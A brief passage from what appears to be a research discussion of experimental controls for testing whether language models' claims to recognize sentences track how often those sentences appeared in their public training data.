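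Nik Khah suggests another control, which is to ask two models about a sentence that is common in one model's training data and rare in the other's. This can be done with two families of open models whose full training data is public. The sentence's style and fame are the same for both models, so if their claims to recognize it are based only on those, the claims should not depend on how often the sentence appeared in each model's training data.

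A single exposure leaves only a faint trace, so a test of verbal claims should start with the documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted eight times. If the claims were unrelated to training, there would still be about a 3% chance of their favoring the inserted document in at least 60 of the roughly 100 pairs, so fewer than 60 would be weak evidence of a connection.
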